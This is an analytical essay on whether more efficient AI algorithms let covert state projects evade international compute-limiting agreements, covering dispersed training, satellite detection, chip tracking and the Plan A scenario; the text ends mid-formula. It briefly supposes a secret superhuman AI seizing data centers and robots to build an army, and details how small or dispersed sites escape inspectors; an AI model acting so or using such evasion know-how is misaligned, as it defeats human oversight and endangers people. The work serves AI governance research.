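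The number of chips needed per user also depends on how many people use the model. A company with millions of customers can keep its chips busy, and the memory needed to hold the model is small per customer. A covert site with 20 agents needs the same amount of memory to hold the model, so it gets much less work out of each chip.

For physical footprint, 3× a year is therefore the better planning figure, though it may be somewhat high. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with an experimental measurement of a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, excluding the effect of hardware. Over two years, that would be only about 1.8× a year. But Artificial Analysis saw better ways of running V4 Pro appear almost daily after its release, so gains can come very quickly while a model is new.

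If the compute needed fell 3× a year, the Navier–Stokes fleet would shrink from between 2,700 and 14,000 GB300s to between 300 and 1,600 after two years. If compute instead fell as fast as price, 13-fold a year, the fleet would need only 16 to 83, few enough to change an inspector's job completely.

### Trading training for inference

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more compute on each problem when running it. The model can reason at greater length, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. This works best when answers are easy to check, as with a formal proof or a program that has to pass a test. It works less well when the model doesn't contain the information a problem requires.

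*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates, without measuring, how a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 with enough extra inference. The 100-day training run would then need 290 H100s instead of 29,000.

According to the Epoch AI estimate that Tadepalli cites, cutting training compute 100-fold would multiply inference compute by 10 to 100. Based on computing speed, the Navier–Stokes fleet used the equivalent of roughly 25,000 to 130,000 H100s for one day, so with the smaller model it would use between 250,000 and 13 million H100-days. The smaller model would save about 2.9 million H100-days of training, so for a single proof the project might use either less compute overall or more. Running such a fleet for a year would take about 100 times as much inference, and the extra inference would then far exceed the training compute saved.

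So the trade suits a project that wants to solve a few hard problems. It also moves much of the need for chips and power from the training site to the sites that run the model. Those sites can be separate from each other because agents can work together while exchanging little data. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts, while each agent in the Navier–Stokes fleet sent a message about once every 20 minutes on average.

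Limits on training don't cover the compute used to run a model. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training and doesn't cover inference, and that neither did a US executive order, since revoked, with a threshold of 10^26. MIRI's plan would allow inference on existing models because they aren't catastrophically dangerous. Barnett acknowledges that if somebody trained a model that was, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters able to run it, and no state could convincingly prove it had deleted every copy.

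Controls on inference wouldn't easily fill the gap. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it. Working technology already exists at commercial providers for 15 of them, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. More hopefully, Barnett suggests that a dangerous amount of extra inference may need a cluster so large that inspectors would be monitoring it anyway. The figures for the Navier–Stokes fleet support this for large fleets of top models, at least for now, but not for a task that a few dozen agents could do.

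### Whether growing demand cancels the saving

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes largely from newer chips that are better suited to inference. If algorithms also cut the compute per task by a factor of 3, the world's chips in mid-2026 could do about 14 times as much work of a given difficulty as those in use a year earlier.

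Companies seem to have no trouble using it. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. That can't last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold rise in a year. Much of the demand comes from harder work, which uses up the savings. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a test had stayed flat or risen even as the price of reaching any given score fell, because newer models are larger and reason for longer.

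Across the industry, rising demand has more than cancelled the saving, and the big declared sites will probably keep growing. But a covert project that needs 10,000 agents of a given ability for a specific job won't need more because companies elsewhere are running millions. The number of chips it needs still falls by perhaps a factor of 3 each year.

That changes if the threshold is relative and the covert project has to outdo a rival's agents, for example by finding flaws in the rival's software before those agents fix them. If the rival's capacity kept growing at 4.6× a year, the project would have to expand its own just as fast to keep up.

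## What smaller sites make easier to hide or disperse

Smaller sites weaken an exposure agreement by making a project easier to conceal or disperse. The response window for a concealed project doesn't open until somebody finds the site. A dispersed project runs at so many sites that losing one matters little, so a rival may be unable to stop the work even if it knows where they all are.

A project can hide its compute without dispersing it, and vice versa. A single hidden site is easy to destroy once a rival finds it, while a company's network of gigawatt campuses is easy to see but hard to knock out all at once. MAIM is vulnerable to both hiding and dispersal because it relies on derailing a project before it succeeds. Plan A is more vulnerable to hiding. Its threat of mutual destruction covers declared compute, however many buildings house it, but hidden chips would survive.

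### Finding a site and recognizing it

To track a data center, an analyst has to learn roughly where to look and then recognize what is there. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group usually learns where to look from company announcements, news reports, social media or existing databases. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched satellite images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

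Cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI uses the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers inside can draw. It expects such an estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a large error. One such mistake produced an unrealistic estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin.

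As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because the group concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, that opened in 2024 or later. But success with large American sites is weak evidence that anyone could find a small one in a country that publishes no building permits. Outsiders also have little public guidance for repeating the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own tracking model privately.

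### From hundreds of megawatts to one

A site of several hundred megawatts is about as easy to spot as a major industrial plant. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025, compares the biggest planned data centers with two aluminum smelters that use 1.2 and 1.6 gigawatts, among the most power-hungry facilities in the world. Outsiders can follow the construction of such a site in satellite images, as Epoch AI did with Colossus 2. The grid operator knows about the site years ahead, since requests in the United States for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Gas turbines on the site also require air-quality permits. Inspectors therefore don't have to search for a site this big, and they need access only for counting the chips and checking what they are used for.

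A foreign government may keep its permits and grid records to itself, and a verifier then has to rely much more on images.

Steelworks, chemical plants and conventional data centers can all draw tens of megawatts, so a verifier searching grid records for an AI site of that size would find a long list of candidates. A smaller site also has less visible equipment. Seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha can remove about 210 megawatts of heat, or 30 each, so the 40-megawatt site in the 10^26 FLOP example would need the equivalent of one or two. An analyst who already suspected the building could probably still recognize it as a data center. But images can't reliably show whether the servers inside contain AI chips, so the analyst would need an inspection or a source inside to find out.

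After the 27-fold gain in efficiency, the same run would draw about 1.5 megawatts, roughly the average use of 1,200 American homes. A hospital or large office building can use that much power and has cooling equipment on a similar scale, so satellite images and electricity bills would give a verifier little reason to single the site out. An inspector inside would immediately recognize a thousand AI chips, but nobody can inspect every building of that size. These judgments about small sites are inferred from their power and cooling needs and can't be tested against Epoch AI's record of larger sites.

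Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, have little confidence in searches for buildings of any size. They divide verification into checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses, which includes ruling out hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips. A violator will choose the check that is easiest to beat, so excellent monitoring of declared sites can't make up for a poor search for hidden ones. They treat satellite images, public information and inspections of suspect sites only as supplements to stronger methods, because they expect a determined state to evade these methods.

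Their scheme also covers only the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, because checking smaller amounts would mean intruding on much more ordinary computing and measuring it more precisely. The 10^26 FLOP run, with its 29,000 H100s, is well within that scope. With 1,070 H100s, it would be at or below the lower limit.

### How training spread to distant sites

In ordinary large-scale training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step, which may take a few seconds, the groups exchange the changes they have calculated, average them and apply the same update to every copy. No group can start the next step until the slowest has finished and all the changes have arrived.

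A rich company can spread a training run across distant sites by paying for fast links. Epoch AI modeled a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. The distance would add at most 5 percent to the training time and less than 1 percent to construction costs. But the run would not be concealed, because each link would need 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable and each site would draw at least 300 megawatts.

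*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this corporate kind of training from training by volunteers over the internet with no central control. A covert state project would fall somewhere between them. It would have a single owner, but that owner would want small sites and ordinary connections, which makes a series of methods from Google DeepMind important.

The series began in 2023 with DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each of M copies of the model trains by itself for H steps. The copies then report how far they have moved, and the system averages the results:

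Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all copies of (θ_old − θ_m)

Here θ_old is the model's parameters at the last exchange, and θ_m is those of copy m after its H steps. A second procedure uses Δ to update the shared model, and every copy continues from there. The average is useful because copies that start from the same point and train on similar data move in broadly similar directions. They also drift apart, so longer intervals between exchanges reduce performance somewhat. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments used up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, which cuts total traffic 500-fold.

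That traffic still came in bursts. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while the copies keep training. Combined with compression, this cuts the bandwidth needed about 100-fold compared with ordinary training. The copies still have to keep pace with each other, however, so a breakdown at one site can hold up all of them.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that dependence in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Each copy trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central program, the synchronizer. The synchronizer needs only a minimum number of copies to report, which can be as few as one, and waits briefly for others if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to copies that have processed more data. A copy that drops out misses some updates, then receives the current model when it returns.

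In simulations with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, eight decoupled copies spent 88 percent of the available time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for conventional training that can continue without its broken parts. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes using the method outside simulations to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can roughly provide.

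Google developed the method to cope with failing hardware and to use spare chips. This matters for an exposure agreement because sabotaging a site affects the others in the same way as a breakdown. Suppose that eight equal sites share a 100-day run and a rival destroys one of them halfway through. The remaining 50 days of work then take 57 days at seven-eighths of the speed, so the run finishes a week late. If a single site had held all the chips, destroying it would have ended the run. To end a dispersed run, the rival would have to disable most of the sites before the project could replace them. Sabotage through software may still work, because the sites share their code and exchange updates to the same model.

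### How dispersed runs compare with the frontier

The published demonstrations are still small. Among the runs for which Douillard and colleagues report the amount of data, the largest trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which comes to about 3×10^22 FLOP. The largest models that companies had trained over the internet by December 2025 took between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that this was about a thousandth of the compute used for the biggest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. *Covenant-72B* (March 2026) reported on a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet links by participants who could join and leave at will. The model performed about as well as conventionally trained models of similar scale.

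Epoch AI sees no technical barrier to much larger decentralized training runs, because developers have not yet combined most of the methods for saving bandwidth. It doubts that volunteer networks will gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade, even though the compute in the largest such runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. A state that already owns the chips wouldn't need volunteers, so Epoch's technical assessment matters more for a covert project than its doubts about recruitment.

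Dispersing training across sites wastes some compute. According to Epoch AI, going from one to eight copies of the model with the earlier DiLoCo methods is as harmful as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much compute as a single site, but nobody has tested anything close to that number.

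The newest method seems to lose less. In Google's comparison, the conventionally trained model averaged 64.4 percent on a set of tests and the decoupled one 64.1 percent. A smaller conventional model in the same paper, trained with about a twentieth of the compute, averaged 53 percent. At that rate, cutting compute by a factor of 1.5 should have lowered the average by about 1.5 points, five times the observed difference. That difference is small enough to be chance, and the decoupled run used only eight copies, so the result doesn't settle how much a widely scattered run would lose.

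Post-training is easier to spread out because producing attempts at tasks requires little communication between machines. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 separate machines or sites to produce attempts for a model with 32 billion parameters. The attempts could come from a version of the model that was a few updates old without harming the training. As post-training grows relative to pre-training, more of the total work can be dispersed.

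### Why efficiency makes dispersal cheaper

A run that needs less compute fits on fewer sites of a given size. Using fewer sites also wastes less compute, so the number of sites falls faster than the compute requirement. If that waste follows the curve that Epoch AI extrapolates, a 27-fold fall in the compute requirement cuts the number of sites about 60-fold.

The exchanges get smaller too. When developers divide compute well between model size and training data, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of compute. A run with 1/27 of the compute would then train a model about a fifth as large, and each exchange would move about a fifth as much data.

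With these savings, existing networks could handle demanding runs. The largest volunteer network that Epoch AI found in December 2025, Templar, performed about 9×10^17 useful FLOP per second. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about three and a half years. The more efficient version, at 3.7×10^24 FLOP, would take about seven weeks, ignoring any further loss from dispersal.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes from a simulation that a developer could split training runs that exceed proposed limits among sites too small to need registration, but that the cost would rise steeply with scale.

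One countermeasure is to cap the bandwidth between declared clusters. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing a group of, for example, 128 chips to communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The group could still send text to users but couldn't take part efficiently in a larger training run. They consider this one of the more practical options, since it needs only small changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. Training methods that need little communication make the cap harder to set. In Google's simulation of eight data centers, conventional training needed 198 gigabits per second and Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84, so a cap that blocks the older method might not impede the newer one. The cap also wouldn't restrict clusters that inspectors don't know exist.

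### What a smaller site doesn't hide

A project also leaves evidence away from its sites, because somebody has to make and deliver its chips. Dividing the chips among more buildings wastes compute, so the project has to obtain more of them.

This is why Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centers. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start counting at a small number of places. Baker and colleagues describe checking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. They expect problems with chips sold before such checks began, although inspectors might be able to trace many of them afterward. Inspectors can't ignore older chips, because Google's newest method can combine different chip generations in one training run.

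Chip records become somewhat less useful for finding projects as the projects shrink. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. A project with 29,000 H100s would hold about one in every 540, and a project with 1,070 about one in 14,700. An inspector choosing at random from a complete list would need roughly 1,600 checks to have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing chip from the larger project, and 44,000 for the smaller. Even 44,000 checks would be much more manageable than searching every building that uses a megawatt.

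Data centers contain many specialized parts besides chips, and the suppliers of those parts also keep records of orders, invoices and delivery addresses. Baker and colleagues suggest combining suppliers' information with financial audits, since accounts are harder to forge when employees can report the forgery. A smaller project places smaller orders, which attract less attention, but it still has to deal with manufacturers, shippers and installers. If it builds something unusual to avoid being seen from above, it may need one of the few contractors able to do the work, and that contractor may tell others about it.

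The need for expert staff depends even less on the size of the site. Making a run 27 times more efficient doesn't let a twenty-seventh of the researchers do it, and a team may need better researchers to use the efficient methods at all. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in developers' technical reports.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
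| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The developers defined these groups differently, and the counts probably leave out many construction workers, maintenance staff and employees of suppliers. The counts also reflect how many people companies chose to involve, which may be far more than a secret project would need. But a dispersed project would need people to build and maintain every site.

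The more people know about a project, the more likely it is to leak. If each person independently had a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be 94 percent with 287 people and 26 percent with 30. The 1 percent is invented, and a government can choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. But they would still depend on how many people know and how far the project can trust them, rather than on the size of the building.

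Baker and colleagues propose several ways to learn what these people know. Employees could meet inspectors regularly in private, report anonymously and receive rewards for revealing violations. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies, and national intelligence agencies could recruit sources or intercept communications. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies rather than through its own work. These methods need little new technology and can work against both hidden and dispersed projects, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

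AI may eventually weaken this evidence too. If AI agents take over most of the engineering, a project could employ far fewer people who understand what it is doing. Baker and colleagues expect some humans to remain as leaders, overseers of the AI systems, and workers who build and maintain the data centers.

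## Whether a small covert project could match a large declared one

Better algorithms help large projects as well as small ones. If a new method triples what 10,000 hidden chips can do, it also triples what a rival's million declared chips can do. A covert project may find it easier every year to match an old model without getting any closer to the best current one. This is the strongest objection to the argument that efficiency gains erode exposure agreements.

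### How an efficiency gain helps both sides

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. For example, training a program to recognize images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model. Both effects come from cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms.

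Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups of developers: a few that spend enormous sums, companies with moderate budgets, and academics or individuals with very little. The biggest spenders reach each new capability first. The other groups reach it in turn as training becomes cheaper, but by then the biggest spenders have developed better ones, so they can keep their lead.

Suppose a declared project trains its model with 10^28 FLOP and a covert one with 10^26, and both projects' algorithms become three times more efficient each year. The table shows each project's effective compute, which is its actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since the start.

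| Years | Declared project | Covert project | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^28 | 10^26 | 100 |
| 2 | 9×10^28 | 9×10^26 | 100 |
| 4 | 8.1×10^29 | 8.1×10^27 | 100 |
| 5 | 2.4×10^30 | 2.4×10^28 | 100 |

The ratio never changes. But the covert project passes 10^28, where the declared project started, after a little over four years. In general,

years behind = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

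If algorithms improved tenfold each year, a covert project with a hundredth of the declared project's compute would be only two years behind. Faster progress shortens this delay without changing the ratio of compute between the two projects.

A constant ratio of compute also means a roughly constant gap in capability. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to AI models, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a hundredfold advantage always adds about 0.77 units on their scale. The frontier advances 0.55 units a year, which makes the gap about 17 months of progress, or 12 to 20 months depending on which family of Llama models the formula's constant comes from. That is a serious lead in a race, though smaller than a factor of 100 might suggest.

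In practice, the gap is likely to widen. Pilz and colleagues' basic model holds budgets constant, but they acknowledge that large investors have historically increased theirs. If the declared project tripled its chips each year while the covert one couldn't buy any, the ratio would rise from 100 to 8,100 in four years. Methods that save more compute in larger runs would widen the gap further. A wider gap would not delay when the covert project passes 10^28.

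### When being larger doesn't help

If the danger begins at a fixed threshold of capability, the important date is when a small project reaches it. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to discover most dangerous capabilities first, and more and more developers to recreate them soon afterward. They suggest that the leaders could use their better models and larger supply of inference compute for defense, such as detecting cyberattacks. But defense may be harder than attack. For example, even an excellent protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

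Military advantages can also have fixed thresholds. A paper from OpenAI on international security lists "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" among the features of AI that matter most. It describes a hypothetical in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Sensors good enough to find a country's missile submarines would threaten its ability to retaliate, even if that country had the better AI models.

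Still, a covert project that reaches a fixed threshold doesn't necessarily gain a decisive advantage over its rival. In the example, an unrestrained declared project would have crossed the threshold four years earlier and had that time to use the capability or prepare for someone else having it. The objection therefore holds up fairly well in an open race, at least for threats the leader can defend against.

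The declared project's advantage is much weaker if an agreement caps or pauses declared projects. Suppose the agreement caps capability at what 10^28 FLOP could produce at the start. The covert project reaches the cap after four years, and after five it has 2.4 times the effective compute that the cap allows. The declared project still owns 100 times as many chips but may not use them to train anything better. More efficient algorithms continue to reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability (the access effect), but projects that obey the agreement can't use them to exceed the cap (the performance effect).

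Pilz and colleagues describe a similar limit that arises without a treaty, which they call a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget could add almost nothing useful, and smaller developers could catch up. If a strategically decisive task had such a ceiling, a declared project's extra compute would eventually stop helping, and a covert project could catch up. Under a ceiling set by treaty, the covert project can also overtake its rivals.

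Under a cap, a declared project can still use extra chips to run more copies of the permitted model. A covert project with a slightly better model might therefore lose to a rival with thousands of times as many agents. In direct contests, however, a small advantage can produce a large gain. Pilz and colleagues give the example of stock trading, where a slightly faster firm can take most of the profit. Conflicts between states are partly like this, which favors the side with more compute as long as it is allowed to keep improving its models.

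The ratio also changes if the two sides have different algorithms. A covert project with a hundredth of the compute would need methods 100 times as efficient to match a declared one. Gaps nearly that large exist. Mertens and colleagues found a 60-fold gap between Microsoft and small developers, but Microsoft, the established company, was the more efficient. A covert project's best hope is to read what the declared projects publish while keeping its own discoveries secret.

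A shortage of chips may also push developers toward better methods. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee, says Chinese companies have turned to algorithms and engineering because they have far fewer good chips than their American rivals. Anthropic instead attributes their success to talent, loopholes in export controls, and copying American models through distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter controls, so it has an interest in that explanation. Neither account shows that a developer with a hundredth of the compute could overtake the leader.

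### How many chips Plan A expects to miss

Plan A is meant to keep any covert project small relative to the declared ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, its planners believe that the two governments could locate about 98.5 percent of existing chips, using customer records for those outside the giant data centers. Because all new chips would go to monitored sites, declared compute would keep growing, while a covert project would have only the chips it had already hidden.

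"Covert AI Projects", a supplement by the AI Futures Project, estimates with an 80 percent interval that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China, equally competently, begins diverting chips a year before the deal. The 1.5 percent that Astral Codex Ten treats as hidden is just above the pessimistic end of this interval.

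The scenario assumes that the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The table converts the estimates to that total.

| Estimate | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of the interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median estimate, before allowing for detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |

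These covert projects are small only compared with the rest of the world's compute. The median estimate is about the size of Colossus 2, the largest site today. Even the 500,000 H100-equivalents that China hides under a hydroelectric dam in the scenario could complete the 10^26 FLOP training run in about six days instead of 100. If a model trained with that much compute were decisive, Plan A's estimates would not be reassuring. The plan depends on dangerous AI needing far more compute than this, or far more research.

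Past smuggling makes the estimates believable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. Indictments and news investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. The median estimate of 660,000 was about 4 percent of the world's chips at the time, well above the top of Plan A's range.

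The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the companies that bought smuggled chips had no need to hide them from the Chinese government. Under Plan A, Chinese officials would be expected to help find hidden chips, and American inspectors could look for them inside China. But if China failed to declare those 660,000, it would already have more than the covert project has in the scenario, without diverting any more. They would be only 0.3 percent of 200 million, so Plan A's low percentages depend partly on how much the world's stock of chips grows before the deal.

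### Why the planners expect a covert project to fail

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win at less than 10 percent. Its team gives three reasons in a reply to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses to the scenario. The project would struggle to avoid detection. It couldn't easily get help from the expert-level AIs in declared data centers, because monitors would notice anyone using them for forbidden AI research. It would also have only about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal.

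The team estimates a roughly 10 percent chance that such a project would secretly build AI better than top human experts before 2040, and about a 50 percent chance that the deal itself collapses or badly weakens by then. One reader of the group's blog objected that China might run a covert project anyway, since joining the deal would slow American progress whether or not the project succeeded. This objection casts doubt on the team's claim that poor odds would make the attempt not worthwhile, though it doesn't make success more likely.

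Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize an interview in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the Plan A scenario, argues that a project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the transparent ones. That may well be true while the declared projects keep advancing. But in Plan A they pause in the mid-2030s, when their AIs are about as capable as top human experts. After that, even a slower covert project could catch up if it kept going without being caught.

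Astral Codex Ten reports that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. A reader of the scenario calculated that its covert project would reach expert-level AI around 2043 and superintelligence around 2044. The reader also estimated that the deal stops the leading companies only about a year short of superintelligence, and asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do that year's work. The AI Futures Project team answered that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project has only 500,000 H100-equivalents, while around half of the world's 200 million were going to AI research before the deal.

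The answer also depends on how quickly algorithms improve, because better algorithms let a project do the same work with fewer chips. The table uses the formula for years behind to show how long a project with one-thirtieth of the chips would need to make up the difference, if it could use every improvement.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Years to offset a 30-fold shortage |
| --- | --- |
| 1.3× | 13 |
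| 1.5× | 8 |
| 2× | 5 |
| 3× | 3 |
| 10× | 1.5 |

If better algorithms made up for its shortage of chips, the covert project would only reach the point where the leading companies stood before the deal. It would then have to do the remaining research itself, with few chips for experiments and perhaps nobody to copy, which could take many years. Even so, a shortage of chips alone won't hold a project back for more than a decade unless algorithmic progress slows to far below its recent rate of 3× to 10× a year.

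The planners know this and want most progress to come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms. Companies would have to publish their research, which would give them less reason to pay for it, since competitors could use the results. Regulators would also steer companies toward methods that are hard to copy, such as huge libraries of training exercises, software designed for particular chips, and techniques that need a lot of compute. According to one participant in the discussion, co-author Romeo Dean has conceded that most of the slowing has to come from regulation, not transparency.

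Transparency also helps covert projects, because they can read the published research. In the scenario, researchers discover continual learning, which lets a model pick up new abilities while people are using it. The AI Futures Project describes the discovery as potentially "a huge gift" to covert projects. By the time the American and Chinese regulators disagree about how dangerous it is, everyone knows about it.

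A critic in the same discussion doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. If they halved its growth rate, a gain of 3× a year would become 1.7×, and the project would offset its shortage in about six years. A gain of 10× a year would become 3.2×, and the project would need about three years. Both periods are much shorter than the decade or more that the plan counts on, so most of the delay would have to come from the research that the covert project must do alone. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post suggesting further research, the team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

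### Whether to stop making chips instead

The same critic proposes a more drastic plan. The two governments and their allies would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them, and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns. They would also destroy the equipment for building those machines and break up the teams that know how to use it. The critic trusts governments much more to control large physical objects than to control ideas.

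To show how a better training technique can spread with less notice than an advanced chip factory would draw, the critic imagines an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset that makes its AI "smoother to use" and, less obviously, smarter. The paper is too vague for outsiders to fully reconstruct the work. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints that a European model is biased against minorities and that a data center is harming fish. By the time its talks with the Indian regulator make progress, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over it.

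Ending chip production would also hinder a covert project, because it couldn't buy replacements for chips that broke. The critic believes most chips break after about five years of use. Making its own would be extremely difficult. Another participant cites China's attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which began around 2019. By 2025 China had a prototype, but it hadn't produced a working chip, and the government's target for that was 2028. The critic thinks rebuilding the whole industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years.

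A successful covert project would also have less to take over in a world without advanced chips and robots. Under Plan A, the world fills with data centers and robots, and a secret superhuman AI might plan to seize a few percent of them and use them to build an army. Without them, it would have to build that industry first, and the critic expects other countries to notice and bomb it. The critic also puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at more than 70 percent.

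The Plan A team accepts that this proposal might be as good as its own, or better, but worries that a small covert project could matter more under it. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips wouldn't give their owner much of an advantage, because they would be one two-thousandth of the declared compute at the start and a shrinking share after that. If the rest of the world had given up AI development, the same 100,000 chips might be enough to run the largest AI project anywhere.

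The team imagines a world in 2040 that has adapted to life without advanced computing and is still debating how to restart AI safely. A covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030, so its 100,000 chips can do the work of 1 to 10 million chips running the 2030 algorithms. It is only a few years from fully automating AI research. The performance effect offers no protection here because nobody else is training AI models.

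If the critic is right about how quickly chips fail, a project that needs 100,000 working chips after ten years would have to start with far more, or keep most of them in storage. The team says it isn't obvious which plan handles covert projects better. The critic also hopes that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories wouldn't attempt a secret project. Another participant replied that frightened governments would agree on a stricter limit, and that each could still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it.

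A less drastic alternative is for governments to restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. A contributor to the scenario thinks this could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would leave fewer chips for a new race if the deal collapsed, and it would be easier to enforce than limits on research. But covert projects would have better algorithms and face smaller declared rivals, which is the opposite of what Plan A is meant to achieve.

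### A breakthrough that needs few chips

Plan A and the proposal to dismantle chip production both assume that dangerous AI will keep needing many chips. Several critics think researchers may find a fundamentally better way for machines to learn. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that progress toward human-level AI depends mainly on people experimenting with small models and publishing what they find. Byrnes expects that once the right method is known, tens of thousands of groups will be able to train a superintelligence.

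The human brain is one reason to take seriously the possibility that a small covert project could match a large declared one. By a rough estimate, the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, the peak speed of a single H100. At that rate, it performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years, the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training runs. A thousand H100s at 40 percent utilization could perform as many in a month. But the comparison leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain before it started learning, and nobody knows how to build a machine that learns so efficiently.

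If somebody found a way to build a strategically decisive AI with a thousand chips, destroying chip factories wouldn't be enough, because that many chips could easily survive the shutdown. One participant suggests halting production of all modern processors until computing returns to roughly its 2005 level. That would affect nearly every industry, and existing machines would still take years to wear out. Plan A's large declared projects would have the new method too, but they would be under a cap.

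The Plan A team considers such a breakthrough unlikely because people have long thought about brainlike designs without success, and sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the leading models use have been rare. The team would worry more if it had reason to expect much more effort to go into finding one under Plan A.

Safety research under Plan A may produce more efficient algorithms that a covert project could use. The plan would put enormous numbers of expert-level AIs to work on making AI safe, and the team behind it concedes that they probably can't succeed without also improving algorithms. Monitors could stop those AIs from openly working on more efficient training, but it would be harder to stop them from discovering something useful by accident. The plan's transparency rules would then require the discovery to be published.

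Some critics would therefore restrict publication of AI research, as governments do with nuclear weapons research, and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. These measures would keep a discovery from the public, but another participant pointed out that both governments would learn of it. Each could then run the new method on a few chips hidden from the other.

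## How long an exposure agreement could hold

An exposure agreement stops working once someone can train a decisive model on hardware too small for inspectors to monitor. If efficiency improves at a constant rate, the time until then is

years = ln(starting requirement ÷ monitoring limit) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

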